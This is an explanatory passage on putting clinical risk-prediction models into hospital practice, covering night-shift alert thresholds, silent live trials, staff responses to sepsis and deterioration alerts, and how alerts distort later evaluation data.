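Yang, Feelders and Siebes (2026), in *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions*, set staffing for an intensive care unit from predicted risks, without using a threshold at all. Their model estimates each patient's chance of needing drugs to raise blood pressure within 24 hours. The method smooths these risks over six hours and slightly reduces them, with the largest proportional cuts to the low ones. It then calculates the number of nurses as follows, where p is a patient's adjusted risk:

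Nurses = sum of p + 1.28 × √(sum of p × (1 − p)), rounded up

The first term is the expected number of patients who will need the drugs. The second is a margin for random variation, large enough to cover demand about 90% of the time if the patients' predicted risks are accurate and their needs are independent. For 30 patients who each have a risk of 0.2, the expected number is 6 and the margin is 2.8, so the unit needs nine nurses.

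Nurses arrive two hours after the request and work for eight hours. The table shows averages over 24-hour simulations, each with 30 patients from MIMIC-IV.

| Staffing policy | Staffing cost | Nurse-hours short | Nurse-hours over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected demand, no margin | 19.9 | 22.9 | 26.4 |
| Call nurses once demand has appeared | 33.9 | 14.4 | 120.6 |
| Expected demand plus a margin | 27.2 | 14.8 | 72.4 |
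| Full method, with smoothing and adjusted risks | 23.4 | 16.6 | 46.3 |
| Perfect knowledge and no delay | 19.3 | 0.0 | 10.6 |

The full method reduces the nurse shortage by 28% compared with staffing for expected demand alone, but costs 18% more. The simpler margin reduces the shortage slightly further and adds another 16% to the cost. Yang and colleagues argue that a shortage in intensive care is much worse than having too many nurses, and a unit that agrees might prefer the simpler margin.

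The paper also reports the average shortage in the worst tenth of hours, but this measure does not allow a fair comparison, because for two of the policies it equals the average over all hours. The simpler margin, for example, has a shortage of 14.8 nurse-hours over 24 hours, or 0.62 per hour, which is also its reported worst-tenth figure. This can happen when a policy has no shortage in at least 90% of hours, because the calculation then includes every hour.

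Three prediction models with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.86 led to almost the same staffing cost, though that range is too narrow to conclude that accuracy is unimportant. Errors in the size of the predicted risks mattered much more than the choice of model. Multiplying every predicted risk by 0.7, which leaves the AUROC unchanged, raised the average shortage from 16.6 to 30.3 nurse-hours.

The simulation is still far from a real staffing plan. It assigns one nurse to each patient expected to need the drugs, treats all nurses as interchangeable, and ignores how sick each patient is. It also measures demand in a particular hour by the chance that a patient will need treatment at some point in the next 24 hours. A unit could use the total as an early sign of a busy day, but it would need shorter-range predictions to decide how many nurses to call in for the next shift.

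## Nights, weekends and cross-coverage

Office hours, from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, make up 40 of the 168 hours in a week. Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues (2024) found in *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* that staff on respiratory wards in Nottingham, England, recorded 76% of complete sets of vital signs outside those hours. A hospital that sets its alert threshold to suit the weekday team is setting it for staff who are on duty only about a quarter of the time.

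Few studies have tested prediction models under cross-coverage. Most of the evidence concerns staffing or simple warning scores, so conclusions about models are largely inference.

### How many patients the night doctor covers

*Adjusting to duty hour reforms* describes night teams at five hospitals in Quebec City with a total of 1,500 inpatients. From 8 p.m. to 8 a.m., three to six residents (doctors in training) covered most of the medical and surgical wards at each hospital. That is roughly 50 to 100 inpatients per resident. The estimate is rough because the residents didn't cover every ward but also saw new patients in the emergency department.

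How many alerts a doctor can answer depends on more than the number of beds. On the Taiwanese ward, one doctor covered all 36 beds at night, as one did in the morning. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Patient severity matters for night-shift workload for internal medicine residents in Taiwan*, counted 847 calls from nurses in 730 nights, or only 1.2 a night. Residents handled more than half by telephone alone. New patients rarely arrived at night, because the beds had filled by the evening. At the American hospital that Devendra and colleagues describe, by contrast, the night resident admits new patients while supervising the intern who covers the existing ones.

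Day and night staffing figures for nurses are harder to find. Staff interviewed for *Patient Harm and Institutional Avoidability of Out-of-Hours Discharge From Intensive Care* described fewer staff, a weaker mix of skills and fewer available specialists outside normal hours, but their accounts don't include a staffing ratio.

*Resident work hours* warns that covering doctors may not know the day team's overall plan for patients whose illnesses evolve over more than one shift. A score could be more useful at night because the night doctor, unlike the day doctor, has never met Mr. Hale. But the night doctor also has to read an unfamiliar chart before deciding what to do, so fewer checks fit into the shift.

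### One threshold for day and night

The capacity-matching threshold is the point in the ranking at which requests just fill the available slots, and it moves when coverage changes. In an invented example, a clinician can make 20 checks per shift and covers 50 patients by day and 100 by night. The chance of a request is 0.1 for an unflagged patient (p0), and a flag raises it by 0.5 (ΔP).

| | Day | Night |
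|---|---|---|
| Patients covered | 50 | 100 |
| Slots per patient | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Capacity-matching threshold | 40th percentile | 80th percentile |
| Patients flagged | 30 | 20 |
| Expected requests | 20 | 20 |

Chan and colleagues prove that, in their model, a fixed threshold is usually the best choice for at most one ratio of capacity to patients. The harm from using the wrong threshold depends on whether it is too high or too low. If risks are evenly spread and the ranking is perfect, as in their example, the day clinician reaches 13 patients who need care with the day threshold but only 7 with the night threshold, because half the slots stay empty. The night clinician reaches 14 with the night threshold and 13 with the day threshold, even though the day threshold leaves 20 of the 40 requests unanswered.

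At night, the drop in staffing matters more than which of the two thresholds is used. By day, two clinicians, each covering 50 patients, together reach 26 who need care. At night, one clinician covering the same 100 patients reaches about 14, and adjusting the threshold can't make up the difference.

Both p0 and ΔP may also change at night. The Taiwanese ward had 1.2 calls a night for 36 beds, or about 0.03 per patient, well below 0.1. Elsewhere, nurses might call more often because no doctor is on the ward. The next table varies one assumption at a time for the clinician with 100 patients. The last column applies Chan's full rule, which uses the smaller of the capacity-matching and score-optimal thresholds.

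| Night conditions | Capacity-matching threshold | Share to flag under the full rule |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 80th percentile | 29% |
| Fewer unprompted requests (p0 = 0.03) | 66th percentile | 34% |
| More unprompted requests (p0 = 0.15) | 90th percentile | 32% |
| Weaker response to flags (ΔP = 0.25) | 60th percentile | 40% |
| Checks take twice as long (10 slots) | Nobody flagged | 29% |

The capacity-matching threshold varies widely, but the best share to flag at night stays between 29% and 40%, compared with 60% by day. In this example, a hospital could choose a reasonable night threshold without knowing p0 and ΔP precisely. For a rare event such as sepsis, the best shares would probably be much smaller.

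### How staff respond at different hours

It is less clear whether staff are slower to act on a warning at night. Kolic, McCartney and colleagues followed 200 patients on a London ward for their first 24 hours (*Factors affecting the clinical response to National Early Warning score triggers*, 2014). The score adds up points for abnormal vital signs and prescribes a response. Staff responded inadequately in 34% of cases at night and 38% by day, a difference that chance could easily explain. The gap between weekends (56%) and weekdays (32%) was much larger. These figures may be unreliable, because the study also reports an overall rate of 27%, which can't be an average of 34% and 38%.

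The study of patients leaving intensive care suggests the opposite about nights, but it included very few patients. Of the 28 who left overnight, 12 had a high warning score on reaching the ward, and staff called for more senior or urgent help for only two of those 12. Of the 12 who left during the day, two had a high score, and staff called for help for both.

Other studies cover only nights or out-of-hours periods. In *Into the Night*, nurses on four medical wards escalated 18 of 109 patients with high scores over 20 night shifts. In Nottingham, 6.5% of high scores outside office hours led to an urgent medical review. Staff did not necessarily neglect the rest, because Nottingham's experienced nurse coordinators screen the alerts, and a patient may already have a treatment plan.

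The Nottingham reviews also show the value of unprompted requests. Of 687 reviews, 101 were for patients who scored below the alert threshold of 5. Doctors changed treatment in 58% of all reviews but in only 38% of those at a score of exactly 5, and changes were more common both above and below that score. Gonem and colleagues suggest that reviews at exactly 5 may often have been requested because the protocol required them, while those below 5 were requested because a nurse was concerned. If a night threshold generates many borderline alerts, responding to them could take time from patients nurses are already worried about.

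Calls to emergency teams are also hard to interpret. *Timing and Location of Medical Emergency Team Activation* counted 185 patients with calls between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., 90 between 5 p.m. and 1 a.m., and 53 between 1 a.m. and 9 a.m. Patients with night calls had the worst outcomes. Staff may have missed milder cases at night, or fewer patients may have deteriorated. *Diurnal Variation in Medical Emergency Team Calls* found much closer rates at a hospital that treats children, with 0.7 calls per 12-hour day and 0.6 per 12-hour night.

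### An evening list, overnight alerts or a central team

A hospital could run its model just before the evening handoff and predict events until the day team returns. The day team could then examine the patients at highest risk, order tests while more services are open, and leave the night doctor a plan. The prediction horizon would need to cover the whole gap, which is 16 hours on a weeknight (17:00 to 09:00) and 64 hours over a weekend (17:00 Friday to 09:00 Monday). The model in Mr. Hale's case predicts events only 12 hours ahead, so predictions made at 16:00 would end at 04:00, half an hour before his transfer.

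A longer prediction horizon might not have helped this patient, because his blood pressure didn't fall until late in the evening. Overnight alerts can use readings that late, and his 23:00 alert did, but the doctor was too busy to reach him for almost two hours. An evening list probably suits patients who are already getting worse by late afternoon, and overnight alerts suit those who change suddenly. A hospital could test both designs on records from past nights to see how many events each catches before staff act.

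Kaiser Permanente, a health system in California, put a central team between the model and the ward. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, tested the program at 19 hospitals. It uses the Advance Alert Monitor, the model that Schuler and colleagues also studied, and works as follows:

1. The model scores ward patients every hour and raises an alert when the 12-hour risk of deterioration reaches 8%.
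2. A nurse working remotely reviews the patient's chart and, if needed, contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital.
3. The rapid-response nurse assesses the patient and contacts the patient's doctor.
4. The remote nurse keeps checking that staff follow the program's procedures.

Ward staff don't see the scores. The rapid-response nurses are on duty day and night and have no patients of their own, so the program reduces the usual difference between shifts.

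The Kaiser model also produces few alerts, about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. If alerts are spread evenly over the day, 100 patients would produce one or two in a 12-hour night. By comparison, Gonem and colleagues cite more than 35 alerts a day per 100 patients for the National Early Warning Score. But at the threshold that keeps its alert volume this low, the Kaiser model detects only 49% of deteriorations.

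Kaiser introduced the program at different hospitals at different times, so Escobar and colleagues could compare patients who reached the alert threshold where the program was running with those who reached it where it was not. Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 15.8% of patients died with the program and 20.4% without it. After adjustment for patient differences, the risk of death was 16% lower with the program (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%).

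This is the strongest evidence for any of the three designs, but it doesn't show that central screening caused the improvement. The study wasn't randomized, and the program also added dedicated nurses, staff training and palliative care procedures. Escobar and colleagues found no clear change in treatment or monitoring that explained the lower mortality, and they couldn't rule out a broader change in hospital culture as the cause. The main results combine all hours, so they don't show whether the program helped more at night.

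Cost is another obstacle. Kaiser spreads the cost of its remote nurses across 21 hospitals, which a single hospital can't do. Nottingham's coordinators are a more modest version, since they work only outside office hours and direct tasks to the doctors on call.

### Predicting who can sleep

Some models guide decisions about overnight care, such as which patients can safely go without routine vital-sign checks. *Effectiveness of an Analytics-Based Intervention for Reducing Sleep Interruption in Hospitalized Patients* (Najafi, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial of one such model, covering 1,930 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco. When the model, a logistic regression, predicted normal vital signs overnight, the patient's own doctors received a notice suggesting that they cancel the checks. They could also dismiss the notice for an hour or for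 the day.

The notice appeared only when the predicted chance of normal readings was at least 90%. At that threshold the positive predictive value was 94%, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *To Sleep, Perchance to Dream*, an American Council on Science and Health article. About six in every 100 patients flagged as stable would therefore have had an abnormal reading.

| | With the notice | Usual care |
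|---|---|---|
| Vital-sign checks per night | 0.97 | 1.41 |
| Longest possible sleep, hours | 4.95 | 4.57 |
| Delirium | 11% | 13% |
| Transfers to intensive care | 49 | 47 |
| Rapid response calls | 68 | 55 |
| Cardiac arrest alarms | 2 | 9 |

The sleep and rapid response figures come from The Hospitalist's *Using a Real-Time Prediction Algorithm to Improve Sleep in the Hospital*. The trial mainly aimed to reduce delirium, but the difference in delirium between the groups could easily be due to chance. The patients' average age was 53, which is young for a delirium trial, and they gained only 23 minutes of possible sleep. The safety results are reassuring, but with about 50 transfers in each group, the trial couldn't rule out an increase in transfers of up to about half.

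Unlike an alert, this prediction gives night staff less to do. On a 30-bed ward, nurses would do about 13 fewer checks a night. Gonem and colleagues cite an estimate of five minutes per check, so this would save just over an hour.

The comparison group had no prompt, so the trial doesn't show that the hospital needed a model to achieve this. *Effectiveness of SIESTA on Objective and Subjective Metrics* (2019) describes a program of electronic prompts and staff education with no risk prediction. Orders to skip night checks rose from 3% to 22% on one unit and from 4% to 34% on another, where nurses also had coaching. A trial comparing a simple prompt with a model-based one would show what the prediction adds.

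Abnormal vital signs may also be the wrong outcome to predict. *Recent Evidence on Factors and Potential Interventions Affecting Patient Sleep* describes a study of 354 stable children who had surgery. Overnight, 62% had at least one abnormal reading, but only 1.4% went to intensive care. Using a model that predicts any abnormal reading to schedule overnight checks would keep many such children awake for little benefit.

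### How night routines change the inputs

When nurses let stable patients sleep, a deterioration model has to use older readings. If most patients go unchecked at 3 a.m., a reading taken then is also more likely to reflect a nurse's concern. A model trained mainly on daytime data could fail to account for this. If a model does learn the pattern, its predictions could just reflect what the nurse already suspected.

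Moving a blood draw can also change how old a model's inputs are. *Sleeping Safely!* (Lee, Savage and colleagues, 2021) describes a children's hospital that moved routine draws for eligible patients from 4 a.m. to midnight or 6 a.m. If a model ran at 7 a.m., the results from the midnight draws would be seven hours old. Many results from the 6 a.m. draws, such as creatinine, wouldn't be ready, so the model would use the previous day's values.

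Using a model to decide which patients can skip overnight vital-sign checks also removes some of the model's future data. Najafi's model used vital signs from previous nights, according to a summary by Joule, a company of the Canadian Medical Association, and those readings don't exist after a night without checks. If a developer retrains the model and treats missing readings as normal, its past predictions will look correct. Leaving out the unchecked nights would remove many of the most stable patients from the data. A hospital could avoid both problems by continuing to check a small random sample of the patients the model classifies as stable.

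*Let Sleeping Patients Lie, avoiding unnecessary overnight vitals monitoring* reports an AUROC of 0.971 on new data for a model that predicts overnight stability from earlier vital signs. That result supports a first trial, but it doesn't measure how well the model would perform after clinicians had followed its advice for several nights.

Models that use nurses' notes and charting habits need the same scrutiny. NEJM Journal Watch summarizes a trial in 74 hospital units, where 0.55% of patients died in hospital in units with one such warning system, compared with 0.95% in units without it. The approach can evidently work, but a hospital with different night charting routines than the trial units would still need to check how well the model performs at night.

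### Separate results for each shift

An average over all hours can hide slow responses at night. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that staff entered an evaluation within an hour for 53% of alerts from TREWS, a sepsis warning system. A hypothetical hospital that received 60% of its alerts by day would have the same average if staff evaluated 69% of day alerts and 29% of night alerts within an hour. That hospital would need to improve its night coverage before working on its model.

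The mix of patients also changes with the time of day. In *Severity of Illness and Mortality According to Time of Admission*, patients who entered intensive care between 6 a.m. and noon were sicker and more likely to die than those who entered at other times. Some may have deteriorated overnight and waited for a bed or a decision. If so, a model that predicts transfers will seem to give longer warning at night because those transfers were delayed.

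For each shift and for weekends, a useful report would give the number of patients per clinician, the number of alerts per clinician, the PPV, and the share of alerts that someone answered in time. An alert counts toward the shift in which it reached someone, and a missed event counts toward the shift in which it occurred. An alert at 06:30 may need its own category, because the night doctor might pass it to the day team without seeing the patient.

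Separating day from night leaves fewer events in each group. The 90-day P-WIN trial recorded 99 events, which would be about 50 each for the 12-hour day and night shifts if evenly divided. With 50 events, a sensitivity of 73% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so a hospital would need a much longer test to detect a moderate difference between day and night. It can measure the number of alerts and the response times much sooner, because those measures use every alert.

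## Running the model live before and after clinicians see it

A replay can estimate how many alerts a night doctor would receive, but not how many the doctor would answer, because there were no alerts on the nights it simulates. It also assumes that the live system would have supplied the same data as the archive. A hospital can check this assumption with a silent trial, in which the model runs on live data but clinicians do not see its output. The hospital has to show clinicians the output to find out how they respond.

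### Why live data differ from the archive

*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes Stanford's system for moving models from research into its hospitals. Developers train a model on a research copy of the records, but the live model reads from the database that the hospital's Epic software uses from minute to minute. The research copy has gone through several rounds of conversion, so programmers have to map each live field to its counterpart in that copy.

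The mapping can fail in ways that a replay would miss. Suppose a laboratory gives its lactate test a new code in March. The archive team later files the old and new results under one name, so a replay of March runs normally. But the live model still searches for the old code, finds no results, and scores every patient as if nobody had ordered the test. A feed can also stop for a few hours, or send temperatures in Fahrenheit to a model trained on Celsius. Limiting the replay to entries that were available at the time doesn't protect against any of these faults.

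Test patients drawn from the archive may also be the wrong ones if they were chosen using information that staff learn only later, such as how long each patient stayed. Corbin and colleagues point out that a silent trial can reveal this problem.

### The steps of a silent trial

1. Fix the model, the threshold and the prediction schedule, and write down the archive result for comparison.
2. Connect the model to the live feed and run it on that schedule for every patient who would get a score in real use.
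3. Save each score with its time and exact inputs, and keep it off clinicians' screens.
4. Wait until the prediction horizon has passed, then link each score to what happened to the patient.
5. Calculate the same measures as in the archive test, and count the alerts in each shift.
6. If the results differ, rebuild the same patients' inputs from the archive and score them again.

The last step helps locate the problem. Suppose a model had an AUROC of 0.85 in the archive test and 0.78 live. If the rebuilt inputs for the live patients give 0.84, most of the loss comes from the live data, and programmers should look for missing or mismatched fields. If they give 0.78, the live data feed is probably sound, and the patients or their care have changed since the archive test.

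The length of the trial depends partly on the outcome the model predicts. Developers can check a predicted blood result within hours, but to check predictions of readmission they need to wait another 30 days after the last patient goes home. If they repair a fault partway through, they need to restart the trial from that day.

### Twelve models at Stanford

Corbin and colleagues ran a silent trial of 12 models from January 11 to February 15, 2023. When a clinician signs an order for a blood test, a model estimates whether the result will be abnormal. The aim is to reduce unnecessary testing. The team had trained and tested the models on orders from 2015 to 2021.

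All 12 AUROCs were lower in the live test, by 0.01 to 0.08 (an average of about 0.05). The table shows the five tests with the lowest live AUROCs and the two with the smallest drops.

| Blood test | Abnormal results, archive | Abnormal results, live | AUROC, archive | AUROC, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium | 6% | 8% | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Carbon dioxide | 16% | 20% | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Magnesium | 15% | 14% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
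| White cell count | 29% | 27% | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Sodium | 12% | 17% | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Platelets | 26% | 21% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Calcium | 11% | 11% | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Corbin and colleagues suggest three possible causes: changes in patients or care since the training period, data that looked available in the archive but weren't available live, and errors in the mapping. They don't estimate how much each contributed. The patients had changed for magnesium, with an average age of 53 in the archive and 62 in the live test. The team recommends that hospitals use silent-trial results to make the final decision about whether to use a model.

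### Live results in London, Germany and Toronto

The drop was larger at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts whether a heart patient will stay one to three days or longer. They ran it silently on 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024. Its predictions were correct 88% of the time in the archive test and 78% of the time live.

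The model's error rate nearly doubled between the archive test and live use, although Rigny and colleagues call the two results consistent. At the archive rate, the model would have misclassified about 126 of the 1,052 live admissions, but it misclassified about 236. Judging by the published figures, short stays, which the model classifies less accurately, rose from about a quarter of patients to more than a third. That shift explains only about one point of the ten-percentage-point increase in errors. The rest arose because the model became about nine points less likely to identify each type of stay correctly.

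Some models perform almost as well live as they do on archive data. In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022) tested models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at three German hospitals in the first half of 2021. The average AUROC at discharge was 0.948 on archive data and 0.942 live. Each hospital had a model trained on its own records up to 2020, so little time had passed between the training data and the live test. When the team applied the models to live data from the other hospitals, the average fell to 0.863.

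This is good evidence that the live feeds worked, but weaker evidence that the models give early warning. By discharge, any delirium or sepsis has already happened, and the record contains much of the response to it. At the end of the admission day, the average live AUROC was only 0.831. The paper gives 0.830 for the archive then, but its overall averages imply about 0.840. Individual results also varied more than the averages. At one hospital, the delirium model's AUROC on the admission day fell from 0.853 to 0.809. The test also wasn't silent, since staff could see the scores and might have prevented some of the predicted events.

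A realistic test on archived data can find some problems before a model goes live. In *Needles in Needle Stacks*, Nagaraj, Goodwin and colleagues (2024) built models for a children's critical care unit in Toronto that detect when staff use a line into an artery or large vein. Each use leaves a distinctive shape in the blood pressure signal. The team first tested the models on selected stretches of signal, then on months of continuous recordings from one bed.

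With 120-second stretches, the arterial model's sensitivity fell from 94.8% in the first test to 28.6% in the second. Its accuracy stayed at about 99%, because line use is so rare that a model can miss most of it and still be right nearly all the time. The model for large veins, which used 60-second stretches, had a sensitivity of 97.4% in the first test and 97.8% in the second. Nagaraj and colleagues think the longer stretches hide brief events.

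The team then ran 60-second versions of the models live on every bed in the unit from November 2023 to February 2024. The models made more than 150 million predictions and identified over 25,000 line uses. This showed that the system could handle the unit's data, but not how often the models were right, because the team was still comparing their output with what observers saw at the bedside.

### Who answers a visible alert

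A hospital that makes alerts visible has to decide who will receive them. With TREWS, the sepsis warning system used at five Johns Hopkins hospitals, a physician or advanced practice provider (such as a nurse practitioner) is expected to open the alert and record whether the patient has sepsis. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) covers two years of its use. TREWS flagged 31,591 of 469,419 patient encounters, including 82% of those with sepsis. Staff evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they evaluated.

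Among patients with sepsis, the median time from alert to antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when staff confirmed the alert within three hours than when they dismissed it or didn't evaluate it. Henry and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, but doctors confirm an alert because the patient appears to have sepsis, and they might have ordered antibiotics just as quickly without the alert.

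Comparing patients by whether anyone evaluated the alert in time, regardless of their answer, partly avoids this problem and gives a difference of 1.12 hours. But doctors who answer alerts promptly may also treat patients faster in general.

A later TREWS study monitored 590,736 patients, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review. Patients whose alerts a provider confirmed had lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter stays. That study wasn't randomized, so it also can't easily separate the effect of the alert from that of the doctor's own judgment.

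At the University of California, San Diego, a sepsis prediction model called COMPOSER sends alerts to nurses in two emergency departments. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* that an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients and would see the alert only after opening the right chart. Nurses open charts more often. The model produced about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. In more than half of cases, the nurse replied that they would notify a physician immediately.

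The study compared 705 days before the alerts began with 145 days afterwards. Of the 1,152 patients with sepsis in the second period, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical forecast based on the first period, adjusted for trends, seasons and differences between patients, was 11.4%. The difference was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 fewer deaths than forecast.

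Less than half of that difference is an actual fall in mortality. The rate fell by 0.8 points from 10.3% before the alerts. The other 1.1 points are a forecast increase that didn't occur. The improvement was statistically significant at only one of the two sites.

A before-and-after study can show that outcomes changed when the alerts began, but not that the alerts caused the change. Boussina and colleagues had no comparison group from the same months, though they report no other improvement projects during the study. Preparations began about six months before the alerts, and staff may have become more attentive to sepsis in general. A hospital can reasonably treat the result as grounds for a randomized trial.

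### Randomized trials of alerts

Random assignment makes it much less likely that sicker patients, more attentive doctors or a change over time explain the result. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports a trial of a model's alerts in four children's emergency departments. The departments switched the alerts on one after another, in random order, over five ten-week periods. The model identified children who were not yet in shock but at high risk of it, so that staff could treat them earlier.

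*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, reports that about 39% of children received the early treatment with or without the alerts. The alerts also had no material effect on how many children went into shock or how soon they received antibiotics.

Other randomized trials have found faster treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one at a Thai hospital in which 68.4% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour with the alert, compared with 60.1% without it. The median time was only four minutes shorter with the alert (46 minutes versus 50), perhaps because care was already fast.

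The same review describes a trial with 598 emergency patients that combined a sepsis flag with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care. Patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. Boussina and colleagues describe what appears to be the same trial as a test of Epic's sepsis score. If so, a score that often performs poorly as an early warning may still help when it reaches someone who can speed up treatment. The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the flag and how much from the pharmacist.

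The largest reported benefit comes from CONCERN, the system based on nurses' charting habits that researchers tested in 74 hospital units. It calculates an hourly risk score from signs of closer nursing attention, such as how often and when nurses assess a patient, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. The American Medical Informatics Association reports that the risk of death was 35.6% lower with the system and stays were more than half a day shorter.

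CONCERN's result complicates the case against models that pick up clinicians' suspicions. A nurse who checks a patient every half hour already suspects a problem and may learn nothing new from the score, but the doctor may not know about the extra checks. The same alert can therefore be late for the nurse and early for the doctor, so an evaluation should set the time of recognition as the point when the alert's intended recipient recognizes the problem.

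Evidence on simpler warning scores is less encouraging. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of reviews, found mixed results for mortality, mostly from nonrandomized studies. The randomized studies showed no clear reduction in unplanned intensive care admissions.

It is hard to tell which features of a system explain these differences. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) found that reports on deployed models often leave out the threshold, how often the score updates, and what the alert looks like. Without those details, another hospital can't reproduce the prediction schedule or estimate the workload.

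### How alerts change later data

If staff respond to alerts and prevent some of the predicted events, the model will look less accurate. Suppose it flags 1,000 patients, 300 of whom would deteriorate without an alert. If the response prevents a third of these events, only 200 patients deteriorate, and the positive predictive value appears to be 20% instead of 30%. A hospital that doesn't allow for this might switch off a model that is helping.

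Retraining on the new data can do more harm. It would lower the model's risk estimates for patients like these, who were safer only because staff responded. The retrained model would then flag fewer of them, and some of the events that staff had been preventing would occur.

Corbin and colleagues built DEPLOYR so that it can hide some of a model's output at random. Suppose the hospital in the example hides one alert in five:

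| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 800 | 200 |
| Patients who deteriorated | 160 | 60 |
| Share who deteriorated | 20% | 30% |

Analysts can use the hidden alerts to measure how accurate the model is when nobody responds to it. To calculate sensitivity or AUROC, they count each patient with a hidden alert five times and exclude patients whose alerts staff saw, so that 200 patients represent all 1,000. The difference between the columns also estimates the alerts' benefit, here 10 percentage points with a margin of error of about 7 points. A hospital can justify hiding alerts only while it is uncertain whether they help.

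Researchers can also compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who should be similar in most other ways. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that Gallo and colleagues used this method to study a deterioration alert that prompts a nurse and physician to meet about the patient. At the threshold, the alert and meeting lowered the share of patients who needed an escalation in care by 10.4 percentage points. The estimate applies only near the threshold, so it doesn't show what the alert does for patients at much higher risk.

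Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. The Sepsis-3 definition depends on staff ordering cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help the patient meet the definition, and the alert then counts as a true positive. The extra tests also enter the record and may raise the patient's next score.

The same process could affect mortality figures. The San Diego departments recorded about 7.2 patients with sepsis a day before the alerts and 7.9 a day afterwards, or roughly 110 more than expected over the second period. If all the extra patients had mild cases that staff would previously have missed, and none of them died, mortality among the others would be about 10.5%, almost the same as before the alerts. That assumption is extreme, since the extra patients may reflect a busy winter and the typical severity of illness at sepsis onset was the same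 in both periods. Reporting deaths among all emergency patients, as well as among those diagnosed with sepsis, would help to settle the question.

### Why an accurate, early alert may not help

Staff may be most likely to dismiss the earliest alerts. Henry and colleagues studied 2,463 TREWS alerts that staff evaluated within three hours, all for patients with sepsis who later received a substantial course of antibiotics. Staff dismissed 712 of them (29%). They were more likely to dismiss an alert when the patient lacked typical symptoms of sepsis, as patients often do when an alert comes early. Dismissal was also more likely between 3 p.m. and 7 a.m., even after the team accounted for differences in symptoms.

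Losses at each step add up. TREWS flagged 82% of patients with sepsis. In a group of patients whom staff had not yet started treating, they evaluated 80% of alerts within three hours and confirmed 71% of the sepsis alerts they evaluated. If those rates applied to the same patients, staff would confirm an alert in time for about 47 of every 100 patients with sepsis. Some of those 47 would have received treatment just as soon without the alert.

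Too many alerts can also lead staff to ignore them. Amusa and colleagues describe a Duke University study of the National Early Warning Score in which the system issued 175,357 alerts, sometimes more than 100 a day for one patient. Nurses ignored 86% of them, and the study found no clear effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. At another large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic sepsis model in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. Even with TREWS, which staff used heavily, Henry and colleagues found that doctors were less likely to evaluate an alert in time if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours.

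Even when staff read and believe an alert, they may be unable to help the patient. In another Duke project that Amusa and colleagues describe, case managers received lists of patients at high risk of readmission. They could arrange help for only about a quarter of the flagged patients, because the hospital lacked the resources and had no set plan for what to do next.
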